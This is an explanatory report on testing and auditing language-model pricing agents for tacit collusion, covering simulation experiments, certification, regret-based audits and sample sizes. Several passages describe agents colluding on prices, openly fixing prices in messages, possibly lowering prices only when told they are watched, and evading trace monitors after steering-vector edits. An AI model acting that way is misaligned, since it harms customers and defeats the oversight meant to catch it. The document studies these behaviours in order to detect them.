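Each run of the main experiment paired two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds. Neither was told that its rival was software, and they could communicate only through their prices. In 21 runs, both agents were instructed to explore many pricing strategies and reminded that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In another 21, the instructions suggested trying risky or aggressive options and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither set of instructions mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

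Prices ended up above the competitive benchmark with both instructions. With the instruction about selling more, prices averaged $1.689 over the last 50 rounds, and the profit index was about 0.55. With the reminder about profitability, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The sentence about selling more added no new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor would typically increase sales, agents with either instruction said yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed what the agents emphasised.

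To find out why, Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of these came from agents with the profitability reminder.

The researchers tested whether a sentence in an agent's notes affects its prices. They took finished runs back to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its price again. In 3,024 trials, the new prices averaged 3.9 cents higher than the originals, on a product that cost $1. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents. Erasing the agent's other notes could also have affected the price, but that alone would not explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

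This is good evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices up, but the evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. When a rival's price was ten cents lower, agents with the profitability reminder charged about one cent less in the next round, and agents with the other instruction charged about a fifth of a cent less. Responses that small would hardly deter a rival that knew about them, though these are averages and a few reactions could have been severe.

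Prices stayed high under several changes to the market, including random shifts in demand and a quality difference between the products. Telling the agents that profit now is better than profit later should in theory make undercutting more attractive, but prices still averaged $1.685, almost the same as without that instruction. A stronger instruction may lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two agents built on a DeepSeek model charged the competitive price when told to give future profits no weight.

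When the two agents had different instructions, the one told about selling more charged less and earned more than its rival. So the retailer could have a commercial reason to choose the more competitive wording, at least if it expects its rival to use the other.

### Telling the agent not to collude

A retailer might forbid collusion in the agent's instructions. Riemer and colleagues tested this with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in text before it answers. They ran two copies against each other 20 times for each instruction. Each run lasted 300 rounds and started near the competitive price, so that any collusion had to develop during the run. They also tried the instructions on GPT-5.4, a much more capable model.

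| Instruction | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek index | GPT-5.4 price | GPT-5.4 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.442 | $1.554 | 0.202 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.188 | $1.474 | 0.000 |
| The same, with a description of how cartels work | $2.068 | 0.013 | $1.474 | 0.001 |
| The same, with a warning about penalties | $1.957 | 0.211 | $1.474 | 0.000 |

The instruction backfired with the DeepSeek agents. They raised their prices almost to the monopoly level but earned less, so customers and sellers both lost. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to the extra text making the small model less rational. It is doubtful that the result still counts as collusion, because the index is 0.188 ± 0.283, a range that includes zero, but customers pay the higher price whatever its cause.

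With GPT-5.4, the same instruction brought prices down to the competitive level. This weakens the paper's broader claim that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude whatever their users tell them. It also means the CMA's suggestion of telling a model not to collude could help one retailer and harm another, and each would have to run a test to find out.

The DeepSeek agents that received the description of cartels show why a test needs to measure prices. Their profit index of 0.013 was almost perfect, but they charged more than a monopolist would.

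### Certifying agents by their behaviour

The certificate that Riemer and colleagues want agents to have before they make market decisions would depend on how they behave in simulations. The researchers leave the full design to others but propose some principles:

- The test markets should be secret and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
- An agent should pass only if it prices sensibly near the competitive level, and low profits alone should not be enough.
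- It should face copies of itself, other agents, and opponents already known to be collusive or competitive.
- The certificate should cover one fixed set of instructions, and any change to the instructions or the model should cancel it.

Competition authorities already have statistical tools for detecting suspicious prices. But Riemer and colleagues argue that, because prices can be high for innocent reasons, an authority that relied on results alone would either miss collusion or punish lawful sellers. A simulation avoids much of this difficulty because its designer knows the competitive price.

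Another objection is the burden on businesses, which depends largely on how much one certificate covers. A certificate for a model would be cheap for the retailer, since the developer could obtain one for all its customers. But the experiments with GPT-4 suggest that the retailer would learn little from it about a particular agent, because one sentence in the instructions can change the price. A certificate for a single agent, product and set of instructions would be more informative, but a shop that rewords its instructions every month would need 12 certificates a year. A retailer can apply most of these principles in its own tests without waiting for a regulator.

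### More sellers and other kinds of market

Economists have long expected collusion to be harder with more firms, and experiments with people confirm it, as Lee notes. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested this with two to five patient agents, with ten runs for each number of sellers. The paper compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price should fall with more sellers, so the last two columns of this table use the logit formula, with the same settings, for the actual number of sellers.

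| Sellers | Price reached | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three agents charged $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. Five agents never settled on a common price, and the $1.51 is the lowest price any of them charged in the final round, averaged over the runs. Competition seems to return as sellers are added, but more slowly than the paper's percentages suggest.

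Riemer and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting demand so that the benchmark stayed about the same. Adding a third DeepSeek agent reduced the profit index from 0.442 to 0.154.

More sellers did not always restore competition. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents decided how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the market price stayed above the competitive level. The paper reports only three runs of this experiment. In economic theory, prices also tend to be higher when sellers compete on quantity than when they compete on price, so the result may not apply to a shop that sets its own prices.

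Auctions are relevant if the retailer's agents bid for advertising space or stock. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. As with prices, the agents received reminders that were true and sounded harmless. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

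*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) describes simpler learning programs that had already colluded in this kind of auction. Their bids averaged 0.3, although each would have earned more if both had bid 0.05. A program that starts by bidding at random has little chance to learn this, because a bid of 0.05 hardly ever wins against another random bid.

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied language models in repeated Dutch auctions, where each bidder decides when to accept the payout a platform posts. The agents colluded when there were few bidders but competed when there were more. The paper concludes that changing the structure of a market can work better than limiting the agents' abilities.

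Messages between agents make collusion easier. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five sellers and five buyers traded for 30 rounds, and the sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure from an authority figure to make more profit increased it. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents used other means of communication to collude. If the retailer's agent can send email, its simulated version should be able to as well. The test should also include any message a manager is likely to send the agent after a month of poor sales.

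### Laboratory collusion under more realistic conditions

Calvano's self-learning programs needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude, which would take more than 40 years at one round every 15 minutes. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) tested what happens when businesses train such programs in advance, choose the most profitable ones, and have them compete for only 10,000 rounds, or about three months at that pace. With equal costs, the chosen programs still reached a profit index of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. When one seller's costs were 20% lower, collusion no longer lasted, because the lower-cost seller had more to gain from undercutting. Calvano's team had found an index of about 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but both programs in that test used the same settings.

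Luo and colleagues also tested language models, in shorter games with only four possible prices. Agents built on GPT-5 mini, given no special strategy or history, mostly charged the competitive price, unlike the agents Fish and colleagues tested. Luo and colleagues could not repeat the earlier experiment exactly because the developer had withdrawn the model it used. Two GPT-5 mini agents with the same instructions as before earned close to the monopoly profit when they were also given a record of earlier rounds against a cooperative program.

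An agent tested with an empty record might pass, then collude after a few months in a market where the rival usually follows its prices. The retailer should therefore give the agent a sales history along with the agent's current notes. Some runs should use the real history, and others should use an invented one in which the rival matched every price increase.

The information an agent sees also affects the prices it sets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways businesses might set up the same kind of agent. Agents that saw every past price and chose a new one each round kept prices close to the monopoly level. Limiting them to 21 fixed prices, or having them assign probabilities to several prices, changed little. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the detailed record with a summary lowered prices more than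 any other single change. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* similarly found that two agents' prices averaged 7% above the benchmark when only one could see the other's past prices, compared with 22% when both could. The retailer could therefore test its agent with and without the rival's price history and see how much profit it would lose by withholding that history.

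Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in two-station markets rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The study did not involve language models, but it suggests that algorithms can collude in real markets as well as in simulations.

### How many trials are enough

Some failures can happen in a single decision, such as a price below cost or a reply the retailer's program cannot read. Suppose the agent answers 300 separate pricing problems without such a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when f is about 1%, so the retailer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. An agent that makes 20,000 decisions a day could still fail about 200 times a day.

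As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. To be confident of no more than 20 failures a day, the retailer needs about 3,000 failure-free trials. For no more than one a day, it needs about 60,000, which is three days' worth of decisions. A computer can check whether a price is below cost, so even 60,000 trials may be practical.

Collusion is harder to test for because it develops over many rounds. A run of 300 rounds counts as a single trial, since each price depends on earlier prices and on the agent's notes. For this reason, Fish and colleagues took one firm from each run when they compared prices under their two instructions.

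| Runs without collusion | Highest plausible share of runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |

Most experiments in this section used between three and 21 runs for each condition. That is enough to show that collusion happens often, but a retailer that wants to show it is rare needs many more. Running 300 tests, each with two agents and 300 rounds, requires 180,000 queries to the model, as many as the retailer's agent would make in nine days if it used one query for each price. A small shop may have to settle for 20 or 30 runs and accept the uncertainty.

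These calculations are also valid only if the trials resemble the situations the agent will face. A business cannot estimate how often the agent will fail during a stock shortage by testing it on three hundred problems about kettles in an ordinary week.

The retailer should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. For example, a run might fail if the average price over the last 50 rounds is more than 5% above the benchmark or the profit index is above 0.1. The retailer should also be careful about rewriting the instructions until the agent passes. An agent that colludes in half of all runs has a one-in-eight chance of passing a test of three runs. If the retailer tries eight wordings that each produce collusion this often, the chance that at least one will pass is about 66%. The retailer should therefore test the wording it chooses again with new runs.

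### Why a pass may not carry over

**Changed instructions.** If a manager adds "protect our margins" to the agent's instructions after the test, the agent needs testing again. The retailer's program could enforce this by comparing the current instructions with the tested version and blocking the agent's prices if they differ. Changes to any other part of the set-up also require a new test. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors who look only at an agent's instructions and model will miss some of what determines its prices, such as how the program presents the sales record.

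**Model updates.** Businesses cannot easily predict whether a new model will raise or lower prices. GPT-5.2 agents still priced far above the competitive level two years after the GPT-4 experiments, while GPT-5 mini agents mostly did not unless they had a cooperative history. These experiments differed in more than the model, so they do not show whether newer models are safer or more dangerous.

**Other opponents.** An agent can compete hard against one rival and cooperate with another. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a language-model agent faced a program that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after a round without a sale. The agent matched the program's price from the third round, and by round 21 both had climbed to the highest price allowed. Another program learned quickly from the agent's prices, stayed just below them and took 71% of the profits.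 After about 200 rounds the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell most of the way to cost.

The retailer usually doesn't know what software its rival uses, so it should test the agent against several opponents: a copy of itself, an agent built on another developer's model, a program that always matches the agent's price, and one that always undercuts it. It can also use the rival's published prices from the past year to build a simple imitation of the rival's responses. If the agent doesn't coordinate prices with its copy, that alone is weak evidence that it won't do so with a real rival, which may be easier to cooperate with.

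**Models that suspect a test.** An agent might behave well only because it has recognised a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by tempting it to misbehave in an artificial situation. An ordinary business request, such as pricing a kettle, may arouse less suspicion, and a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

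Riemer and colleagues have some evidence on whether an agent might behave differently when it is told it is being watched. When they told their DeepSeek agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, the average price fell from $1.669 to $1.619. When they said that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts as well, it fell to $1.566. The margins of error overlap, so the effect may be small or due to chance, but lower prices under monitoring should worry a tester, because the agents might charge more once the test is over. The paper compares the danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

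A model could recognise a test without writing that in its reasoning trace, so checking the trace for signs of suspicion may not be enough. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for such signs in the model's internal computations, but a retailer that rents its model cannot access them and would have to ask the developer.

The retailer can at least make it harder for the agent to recognise the test. Many published papers use two sellers, a cost of $1 and a competitive price of $1.47, and a model may well have been trained on some of them. A test looks much more like ordinary work if it involves a kettle that costs $19.86, a real product name, an untidy sales record and a rival that sometimes runs out of stock.

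The retailer can also run the agent on live data without applying its prices. Rivals and customers then never respond to those prices, and an agent that reads its own sales record may notice that the shop didn't use its last price. Only a limited launch, such as the first 50 products, tests the agent under the conditions it will work in. If the agent priced near the benchmark in every simulation but starts raising prices in the shop, it may have recognised the simulations, and the retailer should stop the agent while investigating.

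## Judging the agent by its prices and results

Once the agent is pricing for real customers, the retailer has a record of what it charged, what it sold and what the goods cost. An agent can't pass an audit of this record by recognising a test, because the audit covers its ordinary work. The audit also doesn't require knowing the competitive price, which the retailer would need to calculate the profit index in a simulated market.

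The most developed method, from Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), checks whether a seller could have earned more by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A competitive seller could have gained little, but a colluding seller could have gained more, because it keeps its price up even when undercutting its rivals would earn more that day. The researchers propose the test as a legal rule, but a business can also run it on itself.

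### Regret and calibrated regret

Suppose a shop charges $10 for an item that costs it $5, and sells 100 a day for a profit of $500. If it had charged $9 and its rivals' prices had stayed the same, it would have sold 130 a day for a profit of $520. Its regret is the difference, $20 a day.

In symbols, a seller with unit cost c that would sell xₜ(p) units at price p in round t would earn:

uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

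If the seller actually charged pₜ in each of T rounds, its regret is:

regret = the maximum, over all prices p, of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)]

This version, called best-in-hindsight regret, compares the record with the best single price. It can miss collusion by a shop that has good reasons to vary its prices. Suppose the shop can charge four prices, and half its days are busy and half are quiet.

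| Price | Profit on a busy day | Profit on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $360 | $160 |
| $8 | $465 | $150 |
| $9 | $520 | $80 |
| $10 | $500 | $25 |

The shop charges $10 on busy days and $7 on quiet ones, and earns $330 a day on average. The best single price, $8, would have earned $307.50, so the shop has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it overcharges on busy days, when $9 would have earned more.

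Calibrated regret catches this. It allows a different replacement for each price the shop charged, such as "whenever you charged $10, charge $9 instead, and leave $7 alone". If σ is a replacement rule of this kind:

calibrated regret = the maximum, over all rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

The shop would have gained $20 a day on half its days, so its calibrated regret is $10 a day. The auditor doesn't need to know which days were busy, because the shop's prices show that it could tell busy days from the others.

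### How the audit works

A shop that always charges $10 has no evidence of what it would have sold at $9. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the seller to give every possible price at least a small chance of being chosen in every round. The choice has to be random because a shop that tried $9 only on busy days would mistake busy-day demand for the effect of the lower price.

The program that applies the agent's prices can charge the agent's price in most rounds and pick one of the allowed prices at random in a few. In every round, it logs the chance each allowed price had of being chosen, the price it charged and the number of units sold. The retailer's limits on daily price changes would need an exception for these trials.

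The auditor uses this log to estimate sales at each price. Suppose the agent had a 5% chance of charging $9 in every round, and the shop sold 130 units whenever it did. The auditor divides 130 by 0.05 to get 2,600 for each of those rounds and counts zero for every other round. Over many rounds, the average is about 130. The method works even if demand and rivals' prices keep changing, and it needs no data on rivals. But the estimate is unstable in a short record because it depends heavily on the $9 rounds, which are only about one in 20.

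An outside auditor who doesn't know the retailer's costs considers a range of plausible costs and uses the one that gives the retailer the lowest regret. The retailer knows its own costs and can skip this step.

Finally, the auditor chooses a target regret r, say $8 a day, and adds a margin of error to the estimate. The seller passes if the total is no more than 2r, or $16. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error and has enough data, a seller whose true regret is $8 or less will pass at least 95% of the time, and one whose regret is $16 or more, even at the most favourable cost, will fail at least 95% of the time. A seller in between could get either result. The margin grows when the seller has tried other prices too rarely, so a seller cannot pass just because there is little evidence against it.

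### What the 2025 version relaxes

Trying every price is awkward for a shop that has good reasons to avoid some of them. It might, for example, always charge $2.99 and never $3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) lets the shop leave prices out, but the auditor then makes the assumption about them that is least favourable to the shop and still fits the data. Sales normally don't rise when the price does, so the auditor assumes that the shop would have sold as many units at an untried price as at the nearest lower price it tried. The resulting measure is called pessimistic calibrated regret.

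Skipping $3.00 barely raises the regret the auditor calculates, since the auditor assumes that price would have earned the shop at most one extra cent per sale. Larger gaps can raise it more. If the shop in the first example tried $8 and sold 155 units, but never tried $9, the auditor would assume 155 sales at $9 and calculate a regret of $120 instead of $20. If it never tried $11, the auditor would assume that it could still have sold 100 units at that price, for another $100 of profit. The shop can skip some prices, but it still has to try those close to the ones it normally charges.

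The 2025 version can also work without a log of how probable each price was. If the seller's pricing changes slowly, the auditor can estimate the probabilities from prices charged in nearby rounds. But a language-model agent may change its price abruptly after writing itself a new note, so the retailer would do better to log the probabilities.

### How a rival can steer an agent

A retailer might prefer the simpler best-in-hindsight standard if its demand never varies and it has no private information about its customers. But a rival can exploit an agent that meets only this standard, because many such agents choose whichever option has the best running total, and old results stay in that total for a long time.

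*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) illustrates the weakness with a small game. Suppose it lasts 1,000 rounds and the agent has three options. For the first 500 rounds, the rival behaves so that option A earns the agent 0.01 a round, option B loses 1 and option C earns nothing. Then the rival changes its behaviour, so that A loses 1 a round, B earns 1 and C still earns nothing.

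By then the running totals are 5 for A, −500 for B and 0 for C. The agent drops A after about five bad rounds and moves to C. B would now earn 1 every round, but its total doesn't recover to zero until the end, so the agent stays with C for the remaining 495 rounds. The rival earns 2 in each of those rounds.

The agent finishes with nothing, but no single option would have earned it more over the whole game, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. Its calibrated regret is about 0.5 a round, because it would have earned that much more by choosing B whenever it chose C.

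Hartline and colleagues (2025) proved that a rival can use this weakness to raise prices. In their example, neither seller has private information, and both charge more than the competitive price for a substantial share of the rounds. Both earn more than they would by competing, and both still pass a best-in-hindsight audit. Two ordinary learners may not cause this problem by themselves. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices become competitive when two sellers both use common algorithms of this type in a simple market where the cheaper seller gets every customer.

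### How much data the retailer needs

In the two Hartline papers, the number of rounds needed is:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of error, P is the highest price, r is the target regret and π is the smallest chance given to any price the seller uses. The formula scales sales so that the most a shop could sell in a round counts as one unit. Lowering α requires relatively few extra rounds, but halving the target regret quadruples the number needed, and cutting π from 5% to 1% multiplies it by 23.

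Suppose the kettle retailer uses five prices from $40 to $50 and gives each at least a 5% chance of being chosen. It wants to detect the $112.50 a week it misses out on by charging $50 when its rival also charges $50. At these prices it could sell at most 50 kettles a week. The formula says it would need about 300 million rounds, which would take roughly 206,000 years at four price changes a day. Even if the retailer could treat all 5,000 of its products as copies of the same kettle, it would need 41 years.

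These figures are large because the formula guarantees the result for any pattern of demand, including the worst. Hartline and colleagues accept that the test suits online markets with frequent transactions and plenty of data, and say that reducing the data needed is an open problem. An advertising auction might supply enough data, but an ordinary shop won't.

A shop that gives up that guarantee can learn something from a much smaller experiment. The kettle retailer could choose between $50 and $42.50 at random each week. If the rival stayed at $50 and weekly sales varied only by chance, about 31 weeks at each price would give the retailer an 80% chance of detecting the difference in profit. A product that sells three units a week instead of 30 would need about 12 years across both prices. The retailer could test its bestsellers one at a time, but its slow sellers only in groups of similar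 products.

The rival may not stay at $50 for the whole week. If it matched the cut immediately, the retailer would sell 37.5 kettles a week at $42.50 and earn about $844, less than the $900 it earned before. The experiment would then seem to show that $50 was the better price. Regret holds the rival's price fixed, so the retailer should use only sales made before the rival reacts. There may be almost no such sales if the rival checks prices every hour.

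Experiments also cost money, though often less than a retailer might fear. If both shops charge $40, a week at a price chosen randomly from the five earns the retailer $725 on average instead of $800. If both charge $50, a random price earns it $975 on average instead of $900, at least until the rival responds. A larger cost may come from customers who feel cheated. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment on customers who had bought an item at a higher price shortly before it was discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months.

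### What a pass or a failure means

If its agent passes, a retailer has some evidence that the agent isn't holding its own price up, but not that prices are low. If the rival always charges $50 for the kettle, the retailer's most profitable price is $42.50. An agent that charges $42.50 has no regret, yet customers pay more than $40 at both shops.

In a model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller uses a learning algorithm with low regret (including low calibrated regret). The other chooses prices from a fixed mix and never reacts to its rival, so it cannot threaten to punish a price cut. If the second seller's choice earns it at least as much as pricing at random would, prices end up at a substantial fraction of the monopoly level, which numerical results suggest is about 74%. Both sellers benefit, but customers in this model buy the same total amount at any price up to the maximum,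 which makes high prices unusually attractive. In the kettle market, a rival that committed to one price would do best at about $41.43, so it would have little to gain from committing.

Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would have high calibrated regret and would fail if it were audited too. This is a good defence of a rule that covers every seller, but it helps less when the retailer can audit only itself.

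A wrong cost figure can also hide a high price. In the first example, $10 becomes more profitable than $9 if the item costs more than about $5.67. A retailer that adds 70 cents of warehouse costs to each item could reduce its calculated regret to zero, even if it would have paid for the warehouse anyway. An outside auditor can also get the cost wrong without any accounting trick by the seller. In a simulation in the 2025 paper, two self-learning programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, twice the example threshold, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market.

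A pass covers only the period in the record. If an agent missed $112.50 a week for four weeks and nothing for the other 48, its average regret over the year would be less than $9 a week. The retailer should check recent months separately, although each check will then have less data. Hartline and colleagues also point out that the audit assesses what happened, not the algorithm itself. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one would pass if the coin landed on the competitive one.

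Failure doesn't prove collusion either, because an agent that prices badly also misses profit. If the rival charges $40 and the agent charges $35, the retailer loses $50 a week and its customers benefit. The retailer should check whether the better price would have been higher or lower. If it was lower and the agent keeps charging more, the agent may be pricing as if the rival would match a cut.

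Holding the price for that reason can be profitable. Hartline and colleagues consider policy regret, a standard that takes a rival's reactions into account, but reject it because it allows outcomes they regard as collusive. Tacit collusion therefore fails their audit, even where it is legal. A retailer that adopts the audit must be willing to give up those profits.

### Simpler checks on prices

A retailer can run some cheaper checks every week on all its products. A strange result can show where an experiment would be worth the cost, although none of these checks measures collusion directly.

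**Price variance.** Colluding sellers may keep prices unusually steady, because each change risks starting a price war. A kettle price that stays at exactly $50 for 13 weeks while costs and demand change is worth investigating. An unchanged price means little if costs and demand are steady too. Agents can also charge high prices that vary a lot, as the GPT-5.2 agents did in the earlier experiments, and random price trials add further variation.

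**Matched price increases.** In the kettle example, the retailer's most profitable price is $30 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If the rival raises its price by $4, a competitive agent should raise its own by about $1. An agent that repeatedly matches the full $4, when the retailer's costs and demand haven't changed, is raising its price more than short-run profit would justify. The retailer would have to estimate the one-quarter figure from its own sales, and a different demand curve could justify a larger response.

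Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher during the week and can reasonably charge more then. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) also prove, in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, that in some games a wide range of learning algorithms cannot make full use of what they learn without their actions becoming linked in ways that carry useful information. Their proof uses a worst-case game, but it is a reason not to treat every link between two agents' prices as a violation.

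**Response to costs.** Competitive and colluding sellers can react differently when costs change. The table shows what would happen if both kettle shops' costs changed together.

| Cost of each kettle | Competitive price | Price that maximises the shops' joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | $36 | $47 |
| $20 | $40 | $50 |
| $26 | $44 | $53 |

A $6 change in cost moves the competitive price by $4 and the joint price by $3. A retailer could easily miss a $1 difference among its usual price changes, and with another demand curve the pattern could reverse. A more useful warning sign is an agent that raises prices soon after costs rise but doesn't lower them when costs fall. The retailer knows its own costs exactly, so this check is easy to automate.

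### What one shop cannot see

Some harmful patterns appear only when someone compares prices across sellers. Suppose two shops each sell a kettle for $40 half the time and $50 half the time, at random. If they choose their prices independently, a customer who checks both shops will find a $40 kettle 75% of the time. If they always choose the same price, she will find one only 50% of the time, and the average lowest price rises from $42.50 to $45. Each shop's price history looks the same in both cases.

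Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove a similar result for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Bidders can reduce the seller's revenue by correlating the random part of their bids. If two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the winning bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently and 1/2 when they always bid the same amount. If the shared randomness is fresh in each round, a test that uses only one bidder's history will do no better than chance, however long the history is. In simulations, comparing pairs of bidders reliably revealed the correlation.

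The researchers also ran auctions with 20 language models from 19 developers, giving each model three different sets of instructions. After they removed the effect of everything an auditor could observe, bids by two agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, and bids by agents on different models had almost none. Increasing the randomness in the models' output weakened the correlation. A retailer whose agent bids for advertising could therefore contribute to correlated bidding without seeing anything wrong in its own bids.

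Comparing bidders can mislead because honest bidders' bids can also move together. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. To wrongly flag at most 5% of apparently honest pairs, a regulator would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how it screened out bidders that might share an operator. Collecting more data didn't lower the threshold. Those bidders weren't language models, but a regulator using such a threshold in a similar market would miss a correlation of 0.053.

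The researchers argue that regulators should instead count how many independent decision-makers a market has. When they grouped 40 bidding identities by operator, they found 23 separate bidders. This grouping raised a standard index of market concentration, the sum of the bidders' squared shares, from 0.07 to 0.23.

A retailer is poorly placed to do any of this. The table shows what different observers can usually find out.

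| Information | Retailer | Online marketplace | Competition authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's costs | Yes | Usually not | On request |
| Rivals' prices | Public prices | All prices on its site | On request |
| Rivals' sales | No | Sales on its site | On request |
| Rivals' costs | No | Usually not | On request |
| Whether sellers share an owner or pricing agent | Rarely | Sometimes | On request |

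A marketplace could calculate how often all its kettle sellers raise prices together, and whether any of them gained customers by undercutting the others. But if it earns a percentage of each sale, it may have little reason to act on the results. An authority can demand costs and logs from every seller, but normally only after something has made it suspicious. The retailer could report a worrying pattern to either, but it shouldn't swap sales and cost records with its rival to settle the question.

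## Reading the agent's reasoning and intervening

An audit may show that the agent keeps charging $50 when $42.50 would earn more that week, but it won't show why. The agent may have misjudged demand, or it may expect the rival to match any price cut. The agent has probably written something about the decision, so the retailer's obvious next step is to read it.

Besides its reasoning trace, the agent may save notes for its next decision and give a manager a justification of the last one. The notes deserve particular attention because they can influence the next price even if they misstate the reasons for the last one. Fish and colleagues showed this influence by replacing the notes. A justification that is never fed back to the model can't influence later prices, and the model may have written it only to satisfy the manager.

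### Misconduct that agents write down

Some agents describe their misconduct openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Their instructions explained how to send messages and said they could stay silent. Cartels formed spontaneously, and the logs show the agents openly discussing price fixing. If the retailer's agent can write to a rival's agent, staff should read those messages first, because they could be evidence of an unlawful agreement.

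Another model can do some of the reading. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a used-car sale in which the seller's agent knows about a defect and the buyer's agent doesn't. During the negotiation, a third agent compares the seller's private reasoning with its messages and raises an alert if it detects deception. The retailer could use the same design for an agent that haggles with suppliers, but not for one that only posts prices, because that agent sends no messages to compare with its reasoning.

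Traces can reveal tacit collusion too. *Faithful yet Collusive* tested pricing agents built on nine models. With two sellers, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a profit index of 0.978, almost the monopoly profit, and openly wrote in their traces that they intended to cooperate. Anyone who read these traces could have spotted the collusion, although according to the paper's subtitle, monitoring traces "cannot detect" it. Similarly, models that cheat on programming tasks often write about it beforehand, and a monitor that reads their traces can catch more cheating than one that sees only their actions.

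### A change in prices that the judges missed

The strongest evidence against relying on traces comes from the second half of the paper by Riemer and colleagues. They altered the model's internals to change how collusive an agent was, then checked whether other models could detect the difference in its traces.

The researchers began with ten runs of two agents built on a small DeepSeek model. They then simulated ten possible continuations from each of the 300 rounds in every run to find out which decisions led to higher or lower profits. From these decisions, they picked 50 that promoted collusion and 50 that promoted competition.

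For each decision, they recorded the model's internal state while it was reasoning. At any one layer of this model, the state is a list of 3,584 numbers. Subtracting the average state for the competitive decisions from the average for the collusive ones gives a direction, called a steering vector. The researchers scaled the vector to a length of one and added a multiple of it to the state at layer 18 of 28 for every word or part of a word the model wrote:

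new state = original state + m × steering vector

A positive m pushes the agent towards collusion and a negative m pushes it towards competition. The fourth column of the table shows the DeepSeek model's own estimate of the probability that the agent was colluding, using only the trace. In the last column, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rates how likely collusion was on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Steering (m) | Average price | Profit index | DeepSeek's estimate | Llama's score |
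|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | $1.494 | 0.013 | 32.4% | 7.60 |
| −35 | $1.506 | 0.045 | 33.6% | 6.91 |
| 0 | $1.669 | 0.442 | 34.3% | 6.21 |
| +35 | $1.738 | 0.625 | 32.4% | 4.40 |
| +50 | $1.766 | 0.781 | 33.7% | 3.22 |

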